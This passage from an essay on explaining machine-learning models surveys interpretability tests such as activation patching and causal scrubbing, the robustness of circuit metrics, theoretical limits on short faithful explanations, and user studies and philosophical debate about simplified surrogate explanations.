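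*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Ayonrinde and Jaburi, addresses this gap by distinguishing behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An account of the lender's program as subtraction followed by comparison is behaviourally faithful to both programs, but explanatorily faithful only to the one that goes through those steps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want an explanation detailed enough to turn into a working program, with stages that a researcher can locate in the network's layers. The network's weights and arithmetic are already known exactly, but the algorithm they carry out is not known.

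Matching the stages is hard because the explanation and the model can take very different forms. The explanation for an applicant with an income of 55 and a debt of 30 contains one intermediate value, 25, while a layer of a neural network may contain thousands of numbers. A researcher has to translate between them, and the translation can itself compute the value the researcher is looking for. Even with the lookup table, a researcher could take the address of the row, which contains income and debt, and subtract the debt from the income. This would "find" a margin that the program never uses.

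Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore adopt three conditions, from earlier work by Harding, for saying that an activation represents something. For the margin, they are:

- **Information.** A researcher can read the margin off the activation.
- **Use.** The network does worse at its task if the researcher removes that information.
- **Misrepresentation.** The researcher can put in the activation from a different case and make the network treat this applicant as if they had the other margin.

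The information condition requires only observation. The conditions on use and misrepresentation require changes inside the network.

### Swapping Texas for California

The basic technique is activation patching. A researcher runs the network on one input and stores its activations, then runs it on a second input. The researcher then repeats the second run, but replaces one activation with its stored counterpart and lets the rest of the computation continue. For example, the network might approve an applicant outside zone Z who has a margin of 25. If the network uses an internal value for the margin, replacing that value with the one from someone with a margin of 10 should turn the approval into a refusal.

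Patching can also test the two properties that comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure. A researcher can corrupt one component in a normal run to see whether the answer depends on it, or restore one component in a corrupted run to see whether that is enough to recover the answer.

Researchers at Anthropic applied this idea to a question about geography. Their language model Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly gave Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have identified the state as Texas and then retrieved the capital, or it might have learned a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The researchers found patterns of activity inside the model, called features, that were associated with Texas. When they replaced these with features for California, the answer changed to Sacramento.

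This is good evidence for an intermediate step, because if the model had only a direct link from Dallas to Austin, changing an internal "Texas" to "California" should not produce the capital of California. But the researchers' diagram of the computation also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so "it went through Texas" is at best the main part of the explanation.

The size of the change also affects what an experiment can show. In related experiments, the researchers suppressed a group of features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, which goes further than switching them off. This shows that the features can push the answer in a certain direction, but it is weaker evidence of how much they contribute at their normal strength.

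A more basic limit is that the features belong to a different model, which *Circuit Tracing*, the paper describing the method, calls a "replacement model". The method uses a transcoder, as Olah's toy example did, but this one spans several layers. It replaces a part of each layer called the multi-layer perceptron, and the researchers trace the computation through the replacement model. The resulting diagram directly describes the replacement model and is only a hypothesis about the original.

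The swap partly makes up for this, because the researchers carried it out in the original model and got the result the diagram implied. But one successful prediction doesn't confirm every line in the diagram. In the toy model mentioned earlier, a cross-layer transcoder turned a chain of steps into a sum of single steps. The direct connection from Dallas to Austin could be a real shortcut or an error of this kind. The method also leaves out what determines which earlier words the model draws information from. The researchers judged that it gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

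### Testing a whole hypothesis

A swap tests one step of an explanation, whereas *causal scrubbing* tests the whole explanation by making every replacement that should be harmless if the explanation is true. The researcher first writes the explanation as a diagram and matches its parts to parts of the network. The procedure then replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent. If the explanation treats a part of the network as irrelevant, the replacement activations for that part can come from any other input.

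Suppose the lender's model is a neural network, and someone explains it with the rule "approved if the margin is at least 20". If this explanation is true of the network, a researcher should be able to exchange the internal margins of two applicants who both have a margin of 25, whatever their incomes and debts, without changing either decision. Replacing the activations that carry postcode with those of a random applicant should also change nothing. But a resident of zone Z with a margin of 25 would receive postcode information from outside the zone about nine times in ten, and the network would then approve a loan it had refused. The explanation therefore fails the test, and since the postcode replacement changed the decision, the researcher can tell that the rule is wrong to ignore postcode.

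A common score for the test uses the network's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are:

loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss).

The random loss is the loss after shuffling the correct answers so that they are unrelated to the predictions. If the original loss is 0.2, the random loss is 1.0 and the loss after scrubbing is 0.3, the explanation recovers 0.7/0.8, or 87.5%. Because the score compares averages, errors can cancel out. If some people lose their loans after scrubbing and an equal number gain them, the approval rate stays the same, so a test based on that rate would miss both changes.

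Causal scrubbing can expose a false hypothesis, but an uninformative one can still pass. A researcher could treat the whole network as a single step that turns applications into decisions. This hypothesis passes perfectly because it allows no harmful replacements, but it doesn't explain how the network reaches those decisions. A detailed hypothesis permits more replacements and so has more chances to fail, which is why passing means more for a detailed explanation than for a vague one.

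The result of the test also depends on what replaces the activation. Researchers sometimes set an activation to zero, or to its average, to see whether it matters. Suppose a network normally uses one component but has a backup that takes over when the component's output is zero. Setting that output to zero would make the component look unimportant, which is the problem of words a and b again, inside the network. Replacing the activation with one from another input avoids this problem here, because the component stays active and passes on the wrong information, so the backup doesn't take over.

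### Scores that depend on the settings

Researchers often describe a mechanism as a *circuit*, a small part of the network that can perform a particular task. To test a circuit, they disable everything outside it and see how well the rest performs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) sets out six choices in such a test:

- how finely to divide the network into parts
- whether to disable parts or the connections between them
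- what to put in place of the disabled activations
- whether to do this at every word or only at some
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

It compares the methods of several well-known studies and finds that no two make all of these choices the same way. A circuit's score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the settings, just as a fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs it was measured on.

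A circuit's measured accuracy can depend heavily on how it is tested. Suppose a component sends its output to ten later ones, and a search selects only one of those connections for the circuit. An edge-level test keeps only that connection. The more common source-level test keeps all ten, including the nine that the explanation leaves out. In the experiments in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. A high source-level score can therefore be badly misleading as evidence for the exact connections in a circuit.

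In their main experiment, Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different work differently. They had five language models of different sizes continue a repeated sequence. After "A B C D … A B C", for example, the model should produce "D". They varied how common the words and word pieces in the sequence were. An automated search, which repeatedly removed the connections with the least effect, found 75 circuits. Those for rare words were larger than those for common ones and contained different connections, as if the models had a separate mechanism for rare words.

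Further tests found no reliable evidence that the models use different mechanisms for rare and common words. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common words, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits alone achieved at least 99% of a circuit's performance. The internal states for rare and common words were also interchangeable. Repeating the search with words of the same frequency also produced different circuits.

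Makou and colleagues suggest that the networks contain redundant routes and that small differences in the data decide which routes the search keeps. The full network may use several routes at once. If so, a circuit shows one way the network can do the task, and saying "the network does it this way" would be no more accurate than naming only word a.

These negative results would mean little if the tests couldn't detect different mechanisms. Makou and colleagues therefore trained small networks to follow a rule after one cue and use a memorized table after another. They disabled components to confirm that the two tasks relied on different parts of the network, and their method detected the difference. So researchers who can look inside a network can sometimes distinguish a rule from a lookup table, at least when they have built the network to contain both. The tests on repeated sequences could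 still have missed differences in accuracy smaller than about one to three percentage points, or differences within a single component.

### Several mechanisms can pass the same test

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) used small networks so that they could check a very large number of possible explanations. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. A program could compute this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or it could check separately for each input being true without the other.

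Méloux and colleagues tried two strategies. In the first, they listed every circuit in the network and found 85 that performed the task perfectly. On average, they found 535.8 consistent ways to read a circuit's activations as steps of logic. In the second, they started with two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network where each might be running. They changed a step of the algorithm, made the matching change in the network, and checked whether the two outputs always matched. Both algorithms passed, with a total of 159 ways of locating them in the network.

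The problem grew with the size of the network. When Méloux and colleagues widened each of the two hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one reading. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity, but didn't remove the problem. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

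These are toy networks, and nobody can list every circuit in a large language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might not arise in large models, but think that anyone who believes this should show why. The number of circuits may also overstate the problem, because disabling the rest of a network creates a smaller one, and many smaller networks could do the task even if the whole network does it in only one way. The two algorithms are harder to dismiss, because Méloux and colleagues tested them by changing the activations of the network itself.

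Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network has a unique ideal explanation in terms of the structures it has learned. The results of Méloux and colleagues show that current tests may fail to identify that explanation, though they don't refute the claim that there is one. In these experiments, choosing the simplest candidate still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues also ask why an explanation should be rejected for a completely different one because it has one extra part. They see more promise in requiring that an explanation account for all of the network's internal states, and that experiments justify whatever it leaves out.

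They also consider whether it matters if an explanation is unique. If several explanations let an engineer predict and control the model's behaviour, the engineer might accept any of them. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, that make the same predictions from different starting points. But someone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses can't accept two incompatible answers.

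Such a person can still make claims that don't depend on choosing between the answers. If every account that passes the tests for the Dallas question includes an internal state for Texas, the claim that the model uses such a state is well supported, even if the accounts differ on where the state is or what happens next. Makou and colleagues similarly recommend repeating the search for a circuit and keeping only the connections that most runs select. The resulting explanation is less detailed than any single circuit, but less likely to include details specific to one run.

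## Why do explanations that people can follow lose accuracy?

People can read and remember only so much, so an explanation they can follow has to be short. But if an explanation correctly predicts the model's output for every possible input, a programmer could write a replacement for the model from that explanation alone. The explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does the model's job. Any explanation much shorter than that must give a wrong prediction for at least one input.

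Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, sets out this argument in terms of algorithmic information theory, which measures how briefly a program can describe something. The Kolmogorov complexity of a function f, written K(f), is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. If an explanation g agrees with f on every input, the shortest program for g also computes f, so K(f) can't be greater than K(g). It follows that if

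K(g) < K(f) − c,

then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x. The constant c allows for the choice of programming language, which slightly affects the length. The argument also covers explanations of mechanism. If an account of the model's steps is complete enough for a reader to work out every output, it too is a program for the model.

K(f) may be far smaller than the stored model. The lender's lookup table has about two million rows, but one sentence with two thresholds reproduces all of them. A neural network with billions of weights could also compute something simple. No general procedure can calculate K(f), so a researcher who has found only long exact explanations usually can't rule out a short one.

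### How many errors, and where

The theorem guarantees only that an explanation will make at least one wrong prediction. Rao also derives a minimum size for the worst-case error. With two possible outputs, however, that error is the same whether an explanation is wrong about one applicant in a million or about half of them.

Rao also claims that every explanation shorter than K(f) has an average error above zero. This is false if some inputs never occur. If nobody from zone Z ever applied for a loan, the lender's short explanation would be right about every applicant even though it leaves out part of the model's rule.

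Another of Rao's theorems concerns models with no pattern, where a coin toss decides the output for each input. The calculation in its proof shows that an explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of outputs will almost certainly be wrong for at least a quarter of the inputs. The theorem claims this for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation could copy three-quarters of a large table and give the more common output for the rest, and it would be wrong for at most an eighth of the inputs. The weaker result still shows that a patternless model has no good short explanation, but a model that predicts well usually does so because it has learned patterns.

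Rao also argues that the necessary length of an explanation grows exponentially with the number of features. The calculation divides each feature's range into intervals and lists one output for every combination. With ten intervals per feature, the table has 100 entries for two features and 10²⁰ for twenty. But a table is only one way to write an explanation. A model that receives twenty features but only subtracts debt from income can be explained in one line, and Rao's own lower limit on the length grows only in proportion to the number of features.

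Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in the quality of the model. They prove that, apart from small terms,

average surprise + length of a complete explanation ≥ average complexity of the correct outputs.

Surprise is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct output. The complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it from the input. A good model has low surprise, so if the correct outputs are complex, a complete explanation must be long. Suzuki and Wang conclude that a complex environment, a good model, a readable explanation and complete faithfulness can't all occur together. By "complete faithfulness" they mean that someone could calculate the model's output probabilities from the explanation, which is a requirement on behaviour. They also conclude that developers should explain only the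 parts of a model's behaviour that matter for its use.

The inequality is less restrictive than this conclusion suggests. A program can contain the output it has to produce, so an output's complexity is never much greater than its length. For the lender, whose outputs are "approve" and "refuse", the inequality requires almost nothing. For a chatbot that writes one-page answers, it can't require an explanation longer than about a page. It becomes demanding for images and very long texts. A complete explanation of a large language model probably needs to be far longer than a page, but that is because of how much the model has learned, which the inequality doesn't measure.

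None of these results shows whether the errors matter. Even a few errors can remove what made the model worth using. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) fitted linear surrogates to neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates matched the network closely but lost its accuracy advantage over simpler models. In several cases, the surrogate predicted the real outcomes worse than a linear model trained directly on the data. Despite their high fidelity, these surrogates could not explain why the network was better than a linear model.

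### One exception and forty exceptions

In the lender's case, adding just one condition, "except in zone Z, where the margin must be at least 30", raises the short explanation's fidelity from 96% to 100%.

Now suppose a lender has 50 zones with 20 applicants each, and forty of the zones have their own thresholds, all above 20. If the rule "approved if the margin is at least 20" mispredicts the decision for 40% of the applicants in each of those forty zones, as it does in zone Z, its fidelity is 68%. Each added exception corrects eight applicants out of 1,000, or 0.8 percentage points. The lender would need 34 exceptions to reach 95% and all forty to reach 100%, and few applicants would want to read a rule that long.

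An applicant doesn't need all forty exceptions, however. The rule "In your zone, we approve loans if the margin is at least 27" has one condition and is right for everyone it covers. It is shorter and more accurate than the general rule, but it covers only 2% of applicants.

Poyiadzi and colleagues, who showed the same effect with circles of different sizes, describe it as a trade-off between complexity, fidelity and *coverage*, which for a surrogate is the size of the region it is meant to describe. In one example, a decision tree with seven end points matched a model on 92% of inputs across the whole range. They argue that a simpler tree could do as well within a well-chosen smaller region.

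They also tested this on diabetes records, using linear surrogates that could drop features. As the neighbourhood around a patient shrank, accuracy generally rose and the surrogates needed fewer features. Under the definition in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026), a surrogate counts as an explanation only for a stated region, and only if its error there is low and its complexity is below a stated limit.

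A smaller region doesn't guarantee accuracy for the cases a reader has in mind. When a LIME explanation lists three words, the reader is likely to think of texts containing those words, but LIME fits its surrogate to the whole neighbourhood, including copies of the text with those words removed. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) found that LIME had higher fidelity than a rival method over the whole neighbourhood, but lower fidelity on the part where the explanation's features are present. The rival method ties its surrogate to that part, and for its short explanations a small average error was in practice also a reliable sign of accuracy there.

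Length is also an imperfect measure of how hard an explanation is to follow. Subhash and colleagues define complexity as the mental effort an explanation requires, but note that the formulas researchers use for it measure size. Anyone can look up a zone in a long list of forty thresholds, but most readers may not understand a one-line formula. A larger model also doesn't always need a much longer explanation. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) measured how much detail a description in words needed to capture a mathematical formula faithfully. The formulas had between 3 and 17 parts, and their size correlated at only 0.28 with the detail required. The correlation might be stronger across a wider range of sizes.

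### Smoothing a heat map

Heat maps for image classifiers involve a similar trade-off between readability and accuracy. The plain gradient shows how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. For many networks it looks like random speckle, and methods such as SmoothGrad average gradients to produce a clearer picture.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, argue that the speckle isn't just noise. Most image networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its sharp corner at zero lets the network's output change abruptly when a few pixels change, and the gradient correctly shows this. Averaging hides it. SmoothGrad's picture is accurate for a smoothed version of the network, a surrogate f̃ that nobody actually builds. Mehrpanah and colleagues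 define the *explanation gap* as

G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

the squared difference between the gradients of the network and the surrogate, added up over the training data. Because the surrogate is usually implicit, they estimate the gap indirectly. They calculate the average fineness of detail in each heat map, which they call its expected frequency, and take the difference between the method's map and the plain gradient. A low expected frequency means a smoother and simpler picture.

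The table gives results for a network trained on photographs and for a network of the same design with the corner of ReLU rounded off. All figures are multiplied by 10,000.

| Method | Complexity, ordinary network | Gap, ordinary network | Complexity, rounded network | Gap, rounded network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
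| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |

For the ordinary network, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM, a popular method that produces smooth patches of colour, gave simpler explanations but had large gaps. Grad-CAM also had the largest gap for two other networks. Rounding off ReLU's corner worked better than either method, because it cut the plain gradient's complexity by about half and left no gap. Some of an explanation's complexity therefore comes from the model's design, and a developer can remove it by changing the design without distorting the explanation. However, the rounded networks learned more slowly, and the figures don't show which type would have been more accurate in the end, because Mehrpanah and colleagues stopped training at a fixed level of accuracy to make the comparison fair.

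The estimated gap also measures much less than the definition does, because it compares only how fine the detail is and not where it lies. A heat map with every highlight moved to the opposite side of the picture would highlight the wrong pixels but have the same expected frequency, and so a gap of zero.

### Nothing but the truth, or the whole truth

An explanation can be short because it simplifies or because it leaves things out. *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes the two. An explanation is *sound* to the extent that each part of it is true of the system, and *complete* to the extent that it describes the whole system. "Approved if the margin is at least 20" is unsound because it is false for some residents of zone Z. "Outside zone Z, approved if the margin is at least 20" is sound but incomplete.

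Rao's theorem treats an explanation as a function with an output for every input, so it doesn't cover explanations that leave some cases open. Such explanations can be both short and free of error.

Kulesza and colleagues built a music recommender that first found artists popular with similar listeners and then chose songs using 100 decision trees. They divided 17 people with no background in computer science into four groups, gave each person up to eight recommended songs with explanations on paper, and asked them why the system had chosen each song.

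| Group | Explanation of each song | Similar listeners shown | Overview of the whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and complete | Examples of the 100 trees | 15 | Yes |
| Medium on both | One tree that imitates them | 10 | No |
| Sound but incomplete | Examples of the 100 trees | 5 | No |
| Complete but unsound | A rule with one feature | 15 | Yes |

The researchers scored each person's understanding from 0 to 10 by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones, and the highest score was 8.4. The sound and complete group had three of the four highest scores, while most of the medium group were near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium explanations to do best and the fullest ones to overwhelm people. Participants in the two groups with complete explanations correctly named an average of 5.5 features that the system used and wrongly named 4.6 that it didn't. Those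 in the other groups averaged 4.3 correct and 6.3 wrong.

Soundness alone helped little. The sound but incomplete group had some of the worst scores, and people who read about the 100 trees expressed uncertainty or asked for more detail about twice as often as the others (7.0 times per person, compared with 3.3). But people trusted the system less when its explanations were unsound. The three lowest trust scores came from people who were given the one-feature rule, and one of them couldn't understand why the explanation kept mentioning loudness.

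With four or five people in each group, these differences could be due to chance. The complete explanations also differed in the kind of information they gave, not just the amount, since only they contained the overview. Half of the participants who referred to the overview described the process correctly, a larger share than for any other part of the explanation. A good summary may therefore have helped more than the extra detail. The participants also had up to two hours to study the material, which is longer than most loan applicants would spend on a letter.

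### A model in full view

A much larger set of experiments tested people who could see the exact model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. In the main design, participants saw a model that used either two features or eight. Half of them saw its formula, while the others saw only its predictions. The rounded predictions were the same for nearly all of the apartments, so differences between the groups came from the presentation. The two-feature formula was

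price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw this formula were best at predicting the model's output. Those who saw the eight-feature formula did worst, worse even than people who saw no formula. The second experiment, with 750 people and lower prices, had the same result. The longer explanation made the model harder to predict even though it was completely accurate. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues hadn't planned the comparison that put the eight-feature formula last, but the result appeared in both experiments, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

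Predicting the model better didn't lead people to use it better. Participants who saw the short formula followed the model no more closely than those who saw only the eight-feature model's predictions, although on average they would have done better to copy either model exactly. They were also worse at noticing a large mistake. The formula valued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet at $1,516,000 because it weights bathrooms so heavily. People who saw a formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't.

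Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, 800 people used two-feature models, and some received a warning that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made people worse at correcting the price if they received no warning, but there was no significant difference among those who did.

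These results don't contradict those of Kulesza and colleagues, who measured how well people could describe a system after studying it, whereas Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues measured how well people used one while making a series of estimates. Other evidence on length is mixed. The review *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports that, in an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues, 100 people took longer over larger explanations and were less satisfied with them. However, *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found that satisfaction with counterfactuals had little to do with complexity and depended more on whether the suggested change was feasible and whether the explanation seemed trustworthy and complete. Satisfaction is a weak guide in any case, since Hase and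 Bansal found no clear link between people's ratings of explanations and their ability to predict the model.

### Easing the conflict

A lender can give different amounts of detail to different readers. An applicant's letter could state the threshold for their own zone, with a link to the general rule and another to the full list of forty exceptions. Kulesza and colleagues similarly suggest letting users start with a concrete example and open a more abstract description if they want it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's formula until someone asks for it. They hadn't tested this, and readers may mistake the part they see first for the whole explanation.

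An explanation can also avoid a long text by answering questions one at a time. If the lender's website lets applicants change the figures on their form and see the new decision, every answer is exact because it comes from the model itself. The length argument doesn't apply, because nobody has to read the full rule. But applicants learn only about the changes they think of trying. Poyiadzi and colleagues propose an interactive tool that shows how a surrogate's accuracy and coefficients change as the user widens the neighbourhood. They also refit the surrogate 500 times at each width to show how uncertain it is. A user could then see where a simple explanation stops working, instead of relying on a width that a programmer chose.

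Stating an explanation's limits takes few words. The lender with forty special zones could write, "We never approve a loan if the margin is below 20. Above that, the decision may depend on your postcode." This is true for all 1,000 applicants and warns them where they need to know more. An applicant with a margin of 25 can't tell from it whether to expect a loan, but won't wrongly count on one. Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, propose pairing explanations so that one prevents false conclusions readers might draw from the other. The warning about unusual apartments shows that a short notice can change what people do, although it pointed out a strange input, not a gap in an explanation.

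The conflict disappears if the model is simple enough to read, because it can then serve as its own explanation. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions should use such models. The loss of accuracy may be small. In the apartment experiments, the models with two and eight features were almost equally accurate, and accounted for about 82% of the variation in prices. A lender whose model has forty thresholds could check whether a single threshold would predict repayment nearly as well. If so, the lender could drop the exceptions from the model, and the short explanation would become exactly true. This won't work for a system that has to answer questions on any subject, because a model short enough to read couldn't contain enough information.

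## Can a simplified and partly false explanation give understanding?

Cynthia Rudin's case for models that people can read rests partly on a claim about every other kind. Rudin wrote in 2019 that explanations of opaque models "must be wrong", a phrase that Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, takes as a starting point. The argument has four steps:

1. If an explanation gave the model's output for every input, people could use it in place of the model.
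2. An explanation that can't replace the model must therefore give a different output for some input, and it is wrong about the model there.
3. The person reading it can't tell whether their own case is one of these.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use a model that people can read directly.

The first two steps hold for any surrogate that predicts an outcome for every input, but not for an explanation that leaves some cases open, such as a rule that covers only applicants outside zone Z. The third step depends on what the lender discloses, because readers can tell whether an explanation applies to them if the lender states its limits.

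How far the conclusion holds depends on how much accuracy a readable model would lose. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, describes a checklist by Jung and colleagues for deciding whether to release defendants before trial. It uses only a defendant's age and any earlier failures to appear in court. On 165,000 cases it did as well as random forests with 64 features, and the same method was competitive in 22 other areas. Páez treats the checklist as a surrogate, but Jung and colleagues fitted it to court records, not to another model's outputs. A court could use the checklist itself, so it is better evidence for Rudin's case. For tasks such as translation and image recognition, where readable models do much worse, people still have to choose between an imperfect explanation and none.

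### Is a surrogate only a rationalization?

People rationalize when they give a respectable reason for something they did for a different one. Critics of surrogates accuse them of a similar fault. In 2022 the philosopher Will Fleisher restated this "rationalization objection" in the form he thought hardest to answer:

1. A surrogate doesn't compute its outputs in the way the model does.
2. It sometimes gives a different output from the model.
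3. An explanation with both of these faults probably gives no significant understanding of the model.
4. Surrogates therefore give no significant understanding.

Some critics go further and claim that readers gain only an illusion of understanding. Fleisher used the weaker conclusion because it is easier to defend and would still make surrogates useless for their purpose. He accepts that surrogates have both faults. LIME, for example, adds up one number per word, while the network it explains does a far more complicated calculation. But he denies that these faults rule out understanding, because many successful scientific models have them too.

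Fleisher's main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of n moles of gas, with R a constant. Physicists derive it by assuming that gas particles don't interact. Real particles do, so the law misdescribes the process and its predictions are slightly off. It is an *idealization*, a deliberate distortion made to bring out what matters. Yet someone who knows the law can explain why a sealed syringe becomes harder to push, and can predict that halving the volume at a constant temperature will roughly double the pressure. Fleisher thinks understanding involves abilities like these. On his account, a person understands why something happened, to a greater or lesser degree, if they accept information about its causes and can use it.

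Fleisher describes three ways in which idealizations help:

- They make a model simple enough to use.
- They mark what doesn't matter. Setting the interactions between particles to zero signals that they have almost no effect on the pressure.
- They isolate one pattern among many. Vampire bats that have fed give blood to bats that have not. Biologists explain how this habit could evolve with a repeated game in which returning favours pays off in the long run. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces without sex. Both assumptions remove real influences on evolution, so that the effect of returning favours stands out.

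He finds all three in LIME. Its equation is simple, it gives unimportant features a score of zero, and it covers only small changes to the case, which a loan applicant is most likely to be able to make.

The gas law refutes the third step of the objection as a general principle. It doesn't show that any particular LIME explanation is a good idealization, and Fleisher concedes that successful uses may be rare at present. The comparison is weakest where LIME gives a score of zero. Physicists set the interactions to zero because they make almost no difference at low pressure. LIME gives zero to every word beyond its length limit, even one that mattered almost as much as the last word on the list. A reader can't tell whether a zero means the word was irrelevant or the list was full. Physicists also know at what pressures the gas law breaks down, while readers of a LIME explanation seldom know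 how wide its neighbourhood was.

Surrogates are easier to check than most scientific models, because a tester can query the model they describe. If surrogates regularly failed these checks, people would have good reason to stop using them. Fleisher's point would still stand, since he argues only that a good surrogate is possible, but it would matter much less in practice.

### Which distortions are acceptable?

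Sullivan agrees with Fleisher that a departure from the truth isn't automatically a fault, and asks how to tell a good one from a bad one. Her example of a bad one is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms could travel much farther. The 5 km limit didn't last, because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Unlike the gas law, which distorts something that hardly affects the answer, the nitrogen model distorted what people wanted to know.

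Sullivan separates such cases with a standard from the philosopher Michael Strevens, who holds that an idealization may distort only what makes no difference to the outcome. She suggests three ways to turn this standard into a test. Let b(x) be the model's output for an input x, and let e(x) be the explanation's output for the same input.

- **Map:** e(x) = b(x) for every x.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the model's output for that case unchanged.
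- **Probability:** a rule such as map or elimination holds with more than a chosen probability.

The lender's short explanation fails the map test, but with its fidelity of 96% it passes a probability version of that test if the required level is 95%. Under elimination, the result depends on the applicant. The explanation treats postcode as irrelevant, which a tester can check by changing the postcode and seeing whether the decision changes. An applicant with a margin of 35 gets the loan at any address, and one with a margin of 10 is refused at every address, so leaving out the postcode is an acceptable idealization for both. For an applicant with a margin of 25, the decision depends on the address, so the same explanation is misleading, even outside zone Z, where it correctly predicts approval.

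Sullivan concludes that feature attributions often fail. For the map test, she cites an experiment in which the best method agreed with the model only about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. She thinks that even 80% may be too low for a claim about causes. She knows of no experiment that applies the elimination test, but Slack and colleagues produced LIME and SHAP explanations that left out the most important feature, and she infers from this that the methods don't reliably pass.

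That inference is weaker. Slack and colleagues set out to defeat the methods, so their work shows that the methods can fail, but not that they often fail in ordinary use. Researchers can already partly test elimination with the sufficiency measure, which removes all the unnamed features at once. Elimination also requires the output to stay the same when any smaller group of those features is removed. Running both tests on ordinary models would show how often attributions fail.

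A tester obtains counterfactuals by running the model itself, which makes them seem safer. Sullivan argues that someone still has to choose which of many true counterfactuals to report, and that a good choice for one purpose may be bad for another. Suppose a lender refuses an applicant mainly because of where they live. Advising them to pay off some debt may be more useful than telling them to move, but it doesn't reveal the main reason for the refusal.

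Advice also depends on how the world works. Suppose an applicant with a margin of 15 learns that an income 5 higher would have been enough. They take a second job that pays 5 more, but borrow 5 to buy a car to get there. The statement was true of the model with debt held constant, but the new debt cancels out the extra income, so the applicant's margin is still 15. To give reliable advice, a lender would need to know how a change in one feature affects the others in real life. According to a survey that Sullivan cites, most methods for generating such advice don't attempt this.

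Her verdict depends on the working assumption that these methods should distort only what makes no difference. The bat model breaks that rule because it leaves out chance and sexual reproduction, which do affect evolution. Someone who follows Fleisher could therefore defend an explanation that leaves out one real influence to isolate another. But biologists who use the bat model know what it leaves out. A comparable letter from the lender would have to disclose that it leaves out the effect of the applicant's postcode, and a list of feature scores contains no such warning.

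Sullivan is willing to consider other standards if someone can justify them. One option is to use LIME, SHAP and counterfactuals together while recognizing the known limits of each, just as chemists use two incompatible models of chemical bonds. This offers some protection against manipulation, because Slack and colleagues found that attacks designed for LIME didn't work on SHAP. However, nobody has settled how to weigh conflicting explanations, and seeing several at once may confuse ordinary readers. Sullivan therefore suspects this approach is useful mainly to engineers who audit models.

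### Does the falsehood itself help?

Fleisher treats the distortions in an idealization as part of what gives people understanding. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, argue that they are merely convenient:

1. An idealization makes a calculation easier or a feature easier to notice.
2. A more accurate model would provide the same information, but with more work.
3. The idealization provides correct information only because, in the relevant respects, it approximates the accurate model.
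4. The true parts therefore carry all the value for understanding, and the false parts only save effort.

For gases, the more accurate model is a series that physicists can extend as far as they like:

PV/NkT = 1 + B/V + C/V² + …

Here N is the number of particles and k is a constant. The B term accounts for interactions between pairs of particles, the C term for interactions between three, and so on. The ideal gas law keeps only the first term, 1. Suppose B/V is −0.005 for some gas, so that pair interactions lower the pressure by half a percent. Compressing the gas to a twentieth of its volume at the same temperature changes B/V to −0.1, a correction of 10%. The series shows that the interactions are negligible in the first case but not in the second. The ideal gas law leaves them out in both cases, which is justified only in the first.

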